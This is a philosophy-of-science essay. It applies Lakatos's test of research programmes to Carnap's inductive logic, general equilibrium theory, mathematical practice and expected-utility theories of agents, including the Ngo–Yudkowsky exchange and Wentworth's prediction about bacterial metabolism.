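Groves mainly argues that Carnap never looked for true axioms, so he can't have given up the search. Carnap thought of an axiom as a proposal that people might find useful for some purpose. In 1953 he compared himself to Aristotle, who wrote down rules for the deductive reasoning people were already doing. Groves thinks Lakatos was misled by Carnap's habit of calling his kind of probability "logical", "objective" and "analytic", by which Carnap meant less than readers would expect. It also counts against Lakatos that a year earlier the philosopher Wesley Salmon had given the opposite account, in which Carnap began by describing how people reason and only later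 claimed to justify it.

Groves seems to be right about the axioms, and this removes the most dramatic part of the charge. But he makes too little of a retreat that he himself describes. In 1952 Carnap envisaged a single inductive method for all problems. By the late 1960s he had agreed with his colleague Abner Shimony that each scientific investigation might need its own system. Groves counts this as a minor change because it leaves the hard core alone. Perhaps it does, but a logic gives much less guidance if its users first have to pick a version for each job. In accepting the change, Carnap also conceded a good part of Lakatos's point about reprogramming.

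Carnap's programme addressed at least one problem that people had posed independently of it, so the claim that it ended up with nothing but its own problems is too strong. Whether a problem came from outside the programme is a more useful question here than whether it is "interesting", which is a matter of taste. The zero probability of laws doesn't count as an outside problem, because Carnap's axioms created it. But people reasoned by analogy long before anyone had an inductive logic. Carnap wanted to capture such reasoning from the start and left the problem largely open. Decades later, Simon Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, derived a new rule for it in Carnap's style, from simple postulates about how observations arise.

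Nelson Goodman posed another outside problem in 1946. If red and black objects have strictly alternated for a long time, a red one should make us expect black next. A reasoner who accepts exchangeability treats the order of observations as irrelevant, so it can't learn this pattern. Carnap replied that learning such patterns needed more sophisticated systems, and he later allowed people to drop exchangeability where order matters. That reply is reasonable, but allowing people to drop exchangeability doesn't give them a theory of what to use instead.

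The part of the charge that holds up best is that Carnap's programme, though it has kept solving problems, has so far had little effect on the people whose reasoning it was meant to improve. Carnap wrote his 1952 book partly for statisticians, and later complained that he had seen no counterarguments from them. Groves has to replace Lakatos's demand for confirmed predictions with a demand for useful formalisations, and even then he admits that there are few examples of scientists using Carnap's systems fruitfully. Statisticians do use mathematics that closely resembles Carnap's, but he can't take much credit for that, because the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had anticipated much of it and Groves finds no demonstrated influence of Carnap on the statisticians. Groves expects future applications, for example in choosing between statistical models.

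### General equilibrium

General equilibrium theory had a much larger following. Each of its agents starts with some goods, prefers some bundles to others, and buys the best bundle it can afford at current prices. In the 1870s the French economist Léon Walras asked whether there are prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that such prices exist under certain conditions on preferences and production, and Lionel McKenzie published a similar proof the same year.

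The proof doesn't tell anyone what the prices will be in a real economy, or whether the economy will reach them. Mark Blaug, in *The Methodology of Economics* (1980), complained that the theory had no empirical content. E. Roy Weintraub replied in *General Equilibrium Analysis* (1985), using Lakatos's vocabulary. He listed the hard core of the programme as follows:

- there are economic agents
- they have preferences over outcomes
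- each independently does the best it can within its constraints
- they make their choices in connected markets
- they have full knowledge of what is relevant
- economic outcomes are coordinated, so economists should describe them in terms of equilibrium

Weintraub argued that the papers from the 1930s to the 1950s were meant to establish whether the programme's core commitments are consistent, and what "equilibrium" has to mean for them to be so, rather than to predict anything. He called this the hardening of the hard core and thought it should be judged as mathematics is. He assigned prediction to the protective belt, which contains applied work in fields such as labour and trade. In 1988 he argued in a further essay that the programme was empirically progressive as well.

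Lakatos gives him some support by allowing that a hard core develops slowly and by trial and error. But the division of labour has a weakness. An economist who studies how wages affect hours of work has to assume that agents choose what they prefer, and hardly ever needs the 1954 theorem. If her predictions succeed, they give that assumption some support, but it's hard to see how they support the existence proof.

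There was also a more specific problem, and economists inside the programme had discovered it more than ten years before Weintraub's book. Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu investigated what the theory implies about excess demand, the amount by which total demand for each good exceeds total supply at given prices. If every agent is rational in the theory's sense, and its preferences are suitably smooth, excess demand has three properties:

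- small changes in prices cause only small changes in it
- it depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing
- its total value across all goods is zero, because people spend exactly what they have

The three economists proved that total excess demand need not have any other properties. For any function with these properties, there is an economy of perfectly rational agents, with no more agents than goods, whose excess demand is exactly that function as long as prices stay some distance above zero. So although rationality tightly constrains what each person does, it places almost no constraint on their total demand.

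The constraint disappears because a change in price also changes people's wealth. If the price of wheat rises, wheat farmers have more to spend, and they may spend enough of it on wheat to raise total demand. *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), a textbook by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, gives a small example. Two people trade two goods, and each starts with 2 units of one good and about 0.77 of the other. Supply equals demand when the first good costs half as much as the second, when they cost the same, and when it costs twice as much. If prices rise where demand exceeds supply, a slight disturbance to equal prices sends the ratio to a half or to two. Even with only two rational people, we can't use the theory to predict prices unless we know the starting prices.

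Critics relied heavily on these results. Alan Kirman's *The Intrinsic Limits of Modern Economic Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes* (1989) argued that economists may have to start from the behaviour of groups rather than isolated individuals. Frank Ackerman, in *Still Dead After All These Years* (2002), treated the failure as beyond repair. Werner Hildenbrand, who had worked on the theory, wrote in *Market Demand* (1994) that the results had destroyed his hope that it would determine an equilibrium.

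The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem doesn't make general equilibrium theory completely untestable. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that an economist who can observe individual incomes as well as prices could find data that contradict the theory. Werner Hildenbrand used British survey data on how spending varies across households to argue that total demand is more regular than individual rationality guarantees. That may well be true, but the regularity would come largely from facts about households, since the theorem shows that rationality alone doesn't guarantee it.

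Many macroeconomists treat the whole economy as a single rational consumer. This restores definite predictions but assumes away the difficulty, because a group of rational people need not behave like one rational person. Lakatos and Zahar never discussed the case, but by their definitions it looks ad hoc, because the programme's heuristic is to explain markets through the choices of separate agents, and the single consumer doesn't follow from that heuristic. Weintraub later gave up Lakatosian appraisal and turned to writing the history of economics.

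### Grading a theory of ideal agents

Lakatos and Groves applied the same test to Carnap's programme and reached opposite verdicts, mainly because they disagreed about what Carnap had originally wanted. Anyone who judges a programme by its problem-shifts therefore needs a statement of its aims from before the trouble began. MIRI's 2014 agenda provides one for agent foundations. Soares described the aim as deconfusion four years later, and a critic could call this an abdication like the one Lakatos saw in Carnap. A defender could answer, as Groves does for Carnap, that the critic has misread the original aim. The 2014 documents are a better guide to that aim than what either side now remembers, and they should settle much of the dispute.

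Weintraub's defence is fair at first, because mathematicians may need years to find out whether a set of commitments is even consistent, and it would be unreasonable to demand predictions from them in the meantime. They can also succeed without predictions, as Arrow and Debreu did when they answered a question Walras had asked eighty years before. But they succeeded in proving that an equilibrium can exist, which doesn't support claims about how markets behave. Defenders who want credit for those claims have to say which results in the protective belt would justify it and how those results depend on the hard core.

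The work of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu also suggests checking on paper what behaviour the axioms rule out. For a single agent, they may rule out nothing. Suppose the delivery robot drives in circles all day. If its utility function can be anything, we can assign 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other, which makes the robot a perfect maximiser of expected utility. The theory excludes behaviour only when we restrict the utility function, for instance by letting it depend only on deliveries. If the restricted theory then predicts the robot's route correctly, most of the credit should go to the restriction.

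## Whether the test carries over to mathematics

Galle could have found no planet where Le Verrier predicted one. No observation could refute Arrow and Debreu's theorem in this way, because observations do not bear on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. If an anomaly has to be a failed prediction and a novel fact has to be an observation, pure mathematics has neither, and Lakatos's test cannot be applied to it.

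Lakatos wrote about mathematics before he wrote about science. The thesis he finished at Cambridge in 1959 grew into *Proofs and Refutations*, a series of articles and, after his death, a book. It has a theory of what mathematicians should do when they run into difficulties, but it doesn't mention hard cores or research programmes. Nagler, Pillin and Sarikaya write in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Lakatos' Undone Work* (2022) that he meant to apply his later ideas about science to mathematics but died before he could. Other people have since tried to do this.

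### Corners, edges and faces

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid on a square base has 5, 8 and 5, which also gives 2. In 1750 Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. Most of *Proofs and Refutations* is an imaginary classroom argument about this formula, with the real history in the footnotes. The teacher opens with a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

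1. Imagine the solid is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a table. One face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Take triangles away one at a time from the outside. Each removal costs either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face. The total again stays the same.
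4. A single triangle is left, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The students then offer counterexamples. A cube with a cubical hollow inside it has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so its total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A picture frame with a diagonal joint at each corner, on the front and back, gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

One response is to deny that the counterexamples are polyhedra. In the extreme case, we would define a polyhedron as a solid for which V − E + F = 2, which makes the theorem true by definition but uninformative. A better response is to find the step of the proof that fails. The picture frame fails at step 1, because it has a tunnel through it and can't be flattened even with a face removed. We can therefore restrict the theorem to solids without tunnels, so that the frame is no longer a counterexample.

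The restriction has a drawback. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a ban on tunnels excludes both the frame and a similar solid that satisfies Euler's formula. Removing the eight diagonal lines at the frame's joints leaves a cube with a square hole through it, whose front and back are each a single ring-shaped face. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2.

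It satisfies the formula because two departures from Cauchy's assumptions cancel. A tunnel lowers the total by 2. A ring-shaped face raises it by 1, since the first line drawn across the ring adds an edge without dividing the face in two. Once we know this we can stop excluding things and write down a formula for all of these solids. If S is the number of separate surfaces, T the number of tunnels and R the number of holes in faces, then

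V − E + F = 2S − 2T + R

| Solid | V − E + F | S | T | R | 2S − 2T + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cube with a hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cube with a square hole and ring-shaped faces | 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Simon Lhuilier published a formula of this kind in 1813. It covers solids that nobody had raised as a difficulty. For example, it gives −2 for a frame with two openings and no ring-shaped faces, which anyone can check by counting. We can also use it backwards to work out how many tunnels a complicated solid has from its corners, edges and faces.

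Lakatos wrote the dialogue before he defined ad hoc changes, but the two responses to the frame fit his later definitions well. Excluding the frame and adopting the general formula both remove the anomaly, but only the formula adds new content, some of which we can confirm by hand. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, describes the choice as between finding the possibly very narrow range in which the original conjecture is true and finding the relationship to which it was a poor first approximation.

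### When an exclusion is worth making

Mathematicians can't always generalise, and some restrictions are valuable. Currie takes a case of Lakatos's from the calculus. Cauchy had announced that if continuous functions (ones whose graphs have no jumps) add up to a convergent infinite series, the sum is continuous too. Niels Henrik Abel found an exception:

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term of the series is a smooth wave, but the sum climbs in a straight line and then drops suddenly at x = π. According to Lakatos, Abel solved this by stating such theorems only for power series, which are sums of multiples of x, x², x³ and so on. This avoided the exceptions but also excluded many functions for which the theorems were true.

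In 1847 Philipp Seidel went back to Cauchy's proof and found an unstated assumption. The series has to converge uniformly, which means that taking enough terms makes the error small everywhere at once, not just at each point separately. Seidel's condition also excludes Abel's series. But it came out of the proof, it explains what goes wrong near the jump, and mathematicians still use it for many other purposes, such as deciding when they can integrate a series term by term. A restriction that is useful elsewhere doesn't seem ad hoc, even if somebody first introduced it to deal with a counterexample.

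Philip Kitcher, in a chapter of *Proofs and Research Programmes* (Frigg, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of a useless definition. Suppose nobody has thought of negative numbers, so 2 − 5 has no answer. A mathematician introduces a new object N, "The Negative", and defines it as the answer whenever a larger number is subtracted from a smaller one. Then 1 − 2 = N = 1 − 3, and the ordinary rules give 2 = 3. The mathematician replies that the ordinary rules don't apply to equations containing N. That restores consistency but makes N useless. Kitcher calls such things "dumb extensions". Actual negative numbers also give 2 − 5 an answer, but they obey nearly all the old rules and let people solve equations they couldn't solve before.

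### What can go wrong with a formal theory

Lakatos drew the bolder conclusion that mathematics is "quasi-empirical". He thought that the consequences of axioms often give grounds for criticizing the axioms themselves. Mathematicians may be surer of some elementary results than of the axioms, and if the axioms contradict those results, the axioms have to change. On the traditional view, by contrast, the axioms are obviously true, and the theorems are true because they are proved from them.

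The most obvious way a mathematical theory can fail is by containing a contradiction, like the one Bertrand Russell found in 1901 in the assumption that every property defines a set. Lakatos also allowed that a consistent theory can be wrong. For example, a formal theory of arithmetic could prove that 0 lacks a certain property, that 1 lacks it, and so on, with a separate proof for each number, and also prove that some number has the property. No contradiction follows by the usual rules, because no single proof can go through all the numbers. But nobody would accept it as a theory of the counting numbers. Lakatos used the term "heuristic falsifier" for an informal result that conflicts with a formal theory in this way.

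Currie notes that this can't be automatic, since the informal idea may be the one at fault. Some philosophers argued that Russell's paradox left no informal notion of a set to check a formal theory against. Ellen Yunjie Shi, in a paper that Nagler and colleagues summarise, rejects the wider quasi-empirical account. Shi accepts that an axiom's consequences can support it but prefers pluralism, on which there is more than one legitimate mathematics.

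Lakatos's test doesn't depend on the bold conclusion. The Encyclopedia is right that a rigorous proof establishes only that the theorem is true if the axioms are, so a formal theory can still be a bad formalisation of what it was meant to capture. Anyone can recognise such a mismatch as an anomaly, whatever they think about the certainty of mathematics.

### Substitutes for the novel fact

In two 1979 papers, Michael Hallett judged a theory's progress by the problems it solves. He drew on David Hilbert, who thought the final test of a new theory was whether it could answer existing questions that it was not designed to answer. This is very close to Zahar's amendment, with problems in place of facts.

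Complex numbers make a good trial of the criterion, though the example is not Hallett's. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians had a formula for cubic equations. Applied to x³ = 15x + 4, it gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

No ordinary number has a negative square, so this looks like nonsense, yet x = 4 solves the equation. Rafael Bombelli proposed to calculate with √−1, now written i, as if it were a number. Then (2 + i)³ = 2 + 11i, and 11i is √−121, so the two cube roots are 2 + i and 2 − i, which add up to 4. But Kitcher explains that Bombelli could find the cube roots only because he already knew the answer. At this stage the new numbers had only rescued a formula, so they earn no credit under Hilbert's test.

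Complex numbers later helped prove a result about whole numbers, which they were not invented to study. Around 1800, Carl Friedrich Gauss and Adrien-Marie Legendre guessed from tables that the number of primes below any large number N is roughly N divided by its natural logarithm. Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin independently found the first two proofs in 1896, and both used complex numbers. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős proved the result without complex numbers in 1948, so the older method is not the only one that works, but it produced a proof half a century earlier.

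In *Lakatos' Philosophy of Mathematics* (1991), Teun Koetsier pays closer attention to the historical record than Lakatos did. He works with research traditions, which are looser than research programmes, and studies episodes such as the appearance of deductive proof in Greece and the transition from eighteenth-century to nineteenth-century analysis (the theory behind calculus). Success on this approach roughly means solving a problem that matters to the tradition by methods the tradition accepts.

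The history of calculus shows why that flexibility might be useful. Eighteenth-century mathematicians substituted freely into infinite series. If 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + x³ + …, then putting x = 2 gives −1 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, a result they ignored. They were solving one problem in mechanics after another, and on Kitcher's account they tried to make their methods rigorous only when the lack of rigour began to interfere with that work. Strictly counting outside problems would make this effort look like mere repair. On Koetsier's approach it can count as progress, because by then mathematicians needed to know which of their results they could trust. But Hallett's criterion is harder to cheat, because mathematicians who set their own standards can hardly fail to meet them. Lakatos had made the same complaint about programmes that solve only their own problems.

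Corfield (2003), in *Beyond the methodology of mathematical research programmes*, discusses algebraic topology, which studies shapes by attaching algebraic objects to them. In the slides for a later talk, *Kuhn and modern mathematics* (Corfield, 2022), he notes that Lakatos had suggested this example himself. It follows naturally from the polyhedra, since students of algebraic topology learn early on to generalise V − E + F. Corfield credits algebraic topology with launching category theory, a general language for comparing mathematical structures, so connections between fields count as achievements alongside solved problems. *Argumentation and the Mathematical Process* (Corfield, 2002) adds knowledge that mathematicians cannot state as theorems, for instance that one theory gives shorter proofs of another's results.

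William Rowan Hamilton's attempt to multiply triples of numbers, in the 1840s, tests all of this. He knew that complex numbers amount to pairs of ordinary numbers, and he wanted to extend their multiplication to triples. Suppose the triples have the form a + bi + cj, with i² = −1. The product ij must also be a triple, say p + qi + rj. Multiply both sides by i. The left side becomes i²j, which is −j. The right side becomes pi − q + r(ij), and since ij contains rj, the coefficient of j is r². So r² = −1, which is impossible for an ordinary number. In 1843 Hamilton found that quadruples do work if the order of multiplication matters (ij = k but ji = −k). Others soon found a system with eight parts, which gives up still more of the ordinary rules.

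Nobody knew which other sizes were possible until 1958, when Raoul Bott and John Milnor, and independently Michel Kervaire, proved that a system of this sort in which one can always divide by anything except zero must have 1, 2, 4 or 8 parts. They used algebraic topology, turning the question about multiplication into one about spheres. Their proofs solved a problem from outside topology that was more than a century old, and linked two fields in a way Hamilton could not have foreseen. Frank Adams's 1960 proof of a closely related theorem, which implies the same result, took more than eighty pages. Six years later Adams and Michael Atiyah proved that theorem in eight pages, using newer tools from the same programme.

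The shorter proof is the weakest evidence of the three, because everyone already knew the theorem. Still, it would be odd to deny it any weight. Kitcher invites anyone who doubts the value of good notation to divide MDXCI by XLIII without translating. (The answer is XXXVII.)

Mathematicians also change the question, and it can be fairly clear whether the change was progressive. After solving the cubic, they solved equations of the fourth degree but repeatedly failed with the fifth. Joseph-Louis Lagrange asked instead why the earlier methods had worked, and studied how certain expressions change when an equation's solutions are swapped. Abel and Évariste Galois built on this and showed that no general formula of the kind they had sought exists for the fifth degree. Lagrange's question was a good one by a standard that has little to do with taste, since answering it settled the original problem.

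### Objections from mathematical practice

Brendan Larvor doubts that either of Lakatos's theories fits modern mathematics. In *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?* (2001), he observes that refutations are rare in mathematics and almost unknown in the twentieth century. Critics have also complained that polyhedra are a special case because people can picture them and count their corners, which is rarely possible with the objects of advanced algebra.

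This objection is serious for the book's title but less so for the test, which needs anomalies rather than refutations. Once we restrict Euler's theorem to solids without tunnels, the picture frame no longer refutes it. The frame is still an anomaly, because the theorem doesn't cover it. Modern mathematicians have many such cases, however carefully they state their definitions.

Larvor describes a field study by the philosopher Mary Leng that partly supports this reply. In spring 1998 Leng attended a seminar in Toronto in which George Elliott was trying to classify a family of C*-algebras, abstract structures with roots in quantum theory. When Elliott needed an intermediate result he had not proved, he added it to the conditions of his theorem, intending to prove it or remove it later. Lakatos's characters also add conditions to theorems, but only after a counterexample, and Elliott had not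 met one. Larvor warns that the habit degenerates if every difficulty becomes a new condition, because the resulting theorem will be trivial. One could therefore check any mathematical programme by seeing whether researchers ever remove the conditions they call temporary.

Larvor's deeper worry is that a universal test, which has to work for Newton, Marx, Freud and Einstein, must ignore whatever is particular to mathematics and will therefore be a crude tool for understanding how mathematicians reason. Larvor prefers to look at their methods, and agrees with the mathematician Yehuda Rav that a proof may contain a method worth at least as much as the theorem. For example, to show that no list can contain all the infinite decimals, Georg Cantor constructed a decimal that differs from the first on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. Kurt Gödel and Alfred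 Tarski later adapted this method, called diagonalisation, to prove some of their most famous theorems about the limits of formal systems.

Larvor is persuasive about understanding, but whether a programme has achieved anything is a cruder question. Lakatos's test can't show why diagonalisation is a good idea, but it takes into account that other people used the method on problems Cantor had never considered, which is about as much as an outsider needs to know.

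The remaining problem is one of taste in deciding how far to stretch a concept. A cylinder has no corners, two circular edges and three faces, so V − E + F = 1, and it is unclear whether a theory of polyhedra should cover it. Currie points out that if we stretch the word "polyhedron" far enough, we will end up counting the edges of continuous functions, and doubts that any general rule could separate interesting stretching from silly stretching. Currie's best suggestion is that the interesting kind leads to interesting new conjectures, which Currie admits is hardly satisfactory.

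Larvor replies that judgements of importance are not arbitrary, because mathematicians give reasons for them and sometimes change their minds. Corfield describes mathematicians accusing another group of having "gone too far" without suggesting that its proofs are wrong. Mathematicians do exchange such reasons, but mostly with people trained in the same field, and a whole field can become inward-looking. Corfield recalls John von Neumann's worry that mathematics could degenerate if mathematicians' sense of what matters drifted too far from that of physicists. Kitcher would let humanity at large have the final say on which problems matter, though most of the time mathematicians can follow the habits of their profession.

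Outside problems reduce the role of taste but don't remove it. Anyone can look up who posed a problem, when, and whether that person was involved in the theory that solved it. How valuable the solution is remains a matter of judgement, and a programme could solve many outside problems that nobody cared about. But researchers tried and failed to prove Gauss's conjecture about the primes for most of a century, which is reasonable evidence that it mattered to people other than those who finally proved it.

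### Judging mathematics as a model

In 1991 four physicists used string theory to count certain curves on a six-dimensional shape, and got 317,206,375. Two mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had counted the same curves by standard methods and got 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians then found a mistake in their computer program, and their corrected result matched the physicists'. This is about as close as mathematics can come to Galle finding Neptune where Le Verrier had predicted it.

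String theory's success here is mathematical, and is no evidence that the universe is made of strings. Michael Atiyah, whom Corfield quotes, thought that correct mathematical predictions of this sort should encourage physicists to believe that their ideas are fundamentally sound. Such predictions do suggest that the ideas are internally consistent, which was in some doubt, but a consistent theory may still not describe our universe.

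Before applying Lakatos's test to a piece of mathematics, we need to know whether its authors offer it as mathematics or as a model of something. If they offer it as mathematics, the anomalies are counterexamples and neglected cases, and the successes are solutions to outside problems, useful methods and unexpected links. If they offer it as a model, they also have to say what it models. Any mismatch between the model and its subject is an anomaly, however good the proofs are, and a success is a correct result that nobody built into the model. For example, Carnap's theorem that universal laws have zero probability is faultless as mathematics but a bad result for a theory of how evidence supports laws.

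Theories of reasoning are especially easy to judge by the wrong standard, because their authors often intend both. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, for example, derived the equations of statistical mechanics from a rule for reasoning with incomplete information, which is to choose the probabilities that assume the least beyond what one knows. Nagler and colleagues report that Eugene Chua applied criteria from *Proofs and Refutations* to this work and concluded that it was degenerative. Such a verdict doesn't require an error in Jaynes's algebra, so a defender can't answer it by rechecking the algebra.

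Hutter's AIXI, an agent that is not part of the world it acts on, also fares very differently under the two standards. The separation between agent and world is an ordinary definition in mathematics and doesn't weaken the theorems about AIXI, but it is an anomaly in a model of a machine. One could protect the theory by restricting it to agents outside their worlds, as one can protect Euler's formula by excluding polyhedra with tunnels through them. The theorems would all still hold, but the theory would no longer cover any machine that anyone could build.

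## What could count as a new success for a theory of agents

In 2021 MIRI published chat logs in which its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued with other researchers about how dangerous advanced AI would be. He drew on expected utility theory, and thought that any AI able to solve many new and difficult problems would weigh up outcomes and plan for them roughly as the theory describes. In one log, Richard Ngo asked what the theory had ever successfully predicted. He meant this as a quick clarification, but he and Yudkowsky discussed it for most of an hour.

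### Ngo's demand for predictions

Ngo first asked whether economics had supplied any such predictions. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because humans evolved to run around the savanna and also went to the Moon. When Ngo repeated that he wanted predictions, Yudkowsky predicted that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way round it. He also predicted that an AI that has learned to solve many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and will multiply these weights to divide its resources between competing plans. The first two predictions were already common knowledge, and nobody could yet check the one about AI.

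Yudkowsky said one should expect this from so general a theory, because people have usually noticed its consequences already. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans enjoy sex. This is more than common sense, because creatures could just as well have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills, and he thought no other theory of the mind specifically predicts that they didn't. Zahar's amendment allows old facts to count, as long as nobody used them to build the theory. But that condition is a problem for Yudkowsky's examples. Expected utility theory began as an account of how people should weigh their hopes against their risks, so it was built on the fact that people have preferences and expectations.

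Ngo agreed that fitting old data is evidence, but he worried that people greatly overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have. He thought testing predictions was about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans. Ngo thought this made it stranger that nobody had used the theory to predict anything about either.

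They then tried probability theory, which both accepted as deep. Asked for a novel prediction, Ngo named the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve almost regardless of how the individual measurements are distributed. Yudkowsky answered that in that case he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as rules for optimal stopping. One such rule is for an employer who sees applicants in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. She should turn down roughly the first 37% and then hire the first applicant who is better than all of those, which gets her the best one about 37% of the time. Yudkowsky called it "cheap" to claim such results, and said they had little to do with what appears inside an advanced AI. The second remark seems right, because the hiring rule, though a real achievement, is advice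 and doesn't predict what an employer will do.

### A crisp abstraction or a metaphor

The argument continued in the comments, and the log of a later conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky reproduces the main exchange. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was holding probability theory to the standards of Newtonian gravity, which could have been false and was tested by the search for Neptune. He saw probability theory as more like arithmetic, a set of valid inferences that no observation could refute. To him, asking what it has predicted is like asking Newton to prove that calculus is powerful. The sensible question is how Newton knew that the planets' motions fit it.

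If we pour a litre of alcohol into a litre of water, we get a little over 1.9 litres. One and one still make two, but the volumes of different liquids don't simply add up. Yudkowsky similarly wanted people to ask how we know that a real system is close to the abstraction, and to stop asking whether the abstraction is impressive.

Ngo accepted this for calculus, because it is clear what each symbol stands for when we apply it to planets. He doubted that expected utility theory is equally clear outside "very limited artificial domains". He said that asking where it goes wrong about AI is like asking where fluid dynamics goes wrong about the economy. Fluid dynamics can't be wrong about the economy, because nobody has specified what would correspond to pressure or viscosity. Ngo wanted advance predictions mainly because they helped him to "distinguish crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".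 People can use a crisp abstraction to derive claims that others can check, whereas a metaphor only lets them recognise examples afterwards.

One commenter objected that Ngo had never said how expected utility theory would fail, and that without this his demand was a way to skip the actual arguments. Ngo replied that outsiders would then have to accept every grand analogy they couldn't refute, including those linking AI to capitalism or cultural evolution. He was happy for Yudkowsky to trust his own intuitions, but thought other people needed some evidence that those intuitions matched reality.

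Yudkowsky's question is the better one, but Ngo is right that we can't answer it yet for most systems. Someone first has to specify which things in the system are the outcomes, the values and the probabilities. Predictions should then be fairly easy to derive, and if a theorist still can't produce any, the theory is probably only a metaphor.

### Prices inside a cell

John Wentworth answered the challenge in the same comments with a prediction about bacteria. He proposed that at any given time we can assign values to all the substances in a cell's metabolism such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He had seen no experiments on this, so he offered it as an advance prediction.

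The standard example involves two sugars, F6P and F16BP, and the molecule ATP, which carries energy around the cell. One enzyme uses up ATP to turn the first sugar into the second. Another turns it back without recovering the ATP:

F6P + ATP → F16BP + ADP

F16BP → F6P + phosphate

If both enzymes work at once, the sugar goes round in a circle and the cell burns ATP. Biologists call this a futile cycle. Now suppose that every substance has a value v and that neither reaction loses value:

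v(F16BP) + v(ADP) ≥ v(F6P) + v(ATP)

v(F6P) + v(phosphate) ≥ v(F16BP)

When we add the two lines, both sugars cancel:

v(ADP) + v(phosphate) ≥ v(ATP)

Running both enzymes at once would make sense only if used ATP were worth at least as much to the cell as fresh ATP. That can't be true if the cell needs energy for anything else, so it should shut down one of the two enzymes.

Liebermeister (2014), in *How enzyme economy shapes metabolic fluxes*, derived nearly the same result seven years earlier. He assumed that cells do not waste enzymes and borrowed from the labour theory of value in economics. He showed that consistent values exist exactly when the active reactions contain no futile mode, which is a set of reactions that could keep running in their present directions without benefiting the cell. The claim about values is therefore equivalent to the claim that cells avoid this kind of waste.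 This goes beyond common sense because it covers combinations of reactions that nobody would notice. A model of yeast metabolism contains 303,894 minimal futile modes, some with as many as 42 reactions. Liebermeister suggested that cells should tightly regulate the enzymes that appear in many of these modes, and the two enzymes in the example ranked near the top of his list.

*Why Optimal States Recruit Fewer Reactions in Metabolic Networks* proves that, surprisingly, a metabolic network optimised for one task uses fewer of its reactions than a typical network does. In simulations of *E. coli* and human cells, this held even when the task was to maximise the total flow through all reactions.

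Liebermeister derived the inequality first, so Wentworth's result is not new, but their agreement supports Wentworth on Ngo's main point. If two people derive the same inequality from different starting points, the abstraction is probably crisp. The agreement is weaker evidence for a theory of agents, because a biologist who has never heard of utility would also expect natural selection to favour cells that don't waste energy. The prediction is therefore hardly novel in Lakatos's sense. Wentworth also noted that it tests only utility. To test *expected* utility, he suggested looking at stored resources such as fat. Their value should be a weighted average of their values in the environments the organism might meet, and the weights, which act as probabilities, should be consistent across resources. He called this idea less fleshed out, and nobody seems to have tested it.

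The simpler prediction holds only approximately. *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics* reports that bacteria usually keep the sugar cycle to a minimum. But it also cites a measurement of another futile cycle that consumed 8.2% of the ATP the bacteria produced when they were growing so slowly that their numbers would take almost three days to double. Jakowec and Finkel (2025) review further cases in *Controlled burn*. One species runs the same sugar cycle, another leaks ammonia and uses energy to take it back in, and a bacterium from the stomachs of cattle builds up and breaks down its energy stores at the same time.

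### When an exception may have a hidden function

Wentworth had expected some exceptions and made a second prediction about them. If a cell runs a wasteful cycle, biologists who look into it should find that the cycle does something useful that nobody had noticed. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, thought this sounded as if a failed prediction would never count against the theory, and asked which part of Wentworth's claim could. Wentworth replied that the second prediction could, because if biologists examined an exception and found nothing new going on, it would be "a very big strike" against expected utility theory.

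Another commenter defended this kind of reasoning with an example from physics. Anyone who saw an engine that seemed to beat the theoretical limit on efficiency would look for a hidden source of energy rather than give up thermodynamics. That is reasonable, but largely because thermodynamics has a long record of success, which expected utility theory doesn't have as an account of cells.

Le Verrier's appeal to a hidden planet was legitimate for both Neptune and Vulcan, because it gave astronomers somewhere to look. "This cycle has some function" is too vague to guide biologists in the same way. To make it a comparable hypothesis, someone has to name the function and derive a consequence other than the cycle itself. Biologists have done this for several cycles, with mixed results.

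One proposal is that a cell wastes energy on the sugar cycle so that it can switch quickly between foods. The model in *Glycolysis/gluconeogenesis specialization in microbes is driven by biochemical constraints of flux sensing* implies that a cell can't grow fast, waste little and switch quickly in both directions all at once, so species should specialise. Experiments supported this, and the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* turned out to have the opposite preference from *E. coli*. Of these cases, this is the closest to the prediction of Neptune, because the prediction concerned something other than the cycle. However, the result doesn't directly show why any particular cell runs the cycle.

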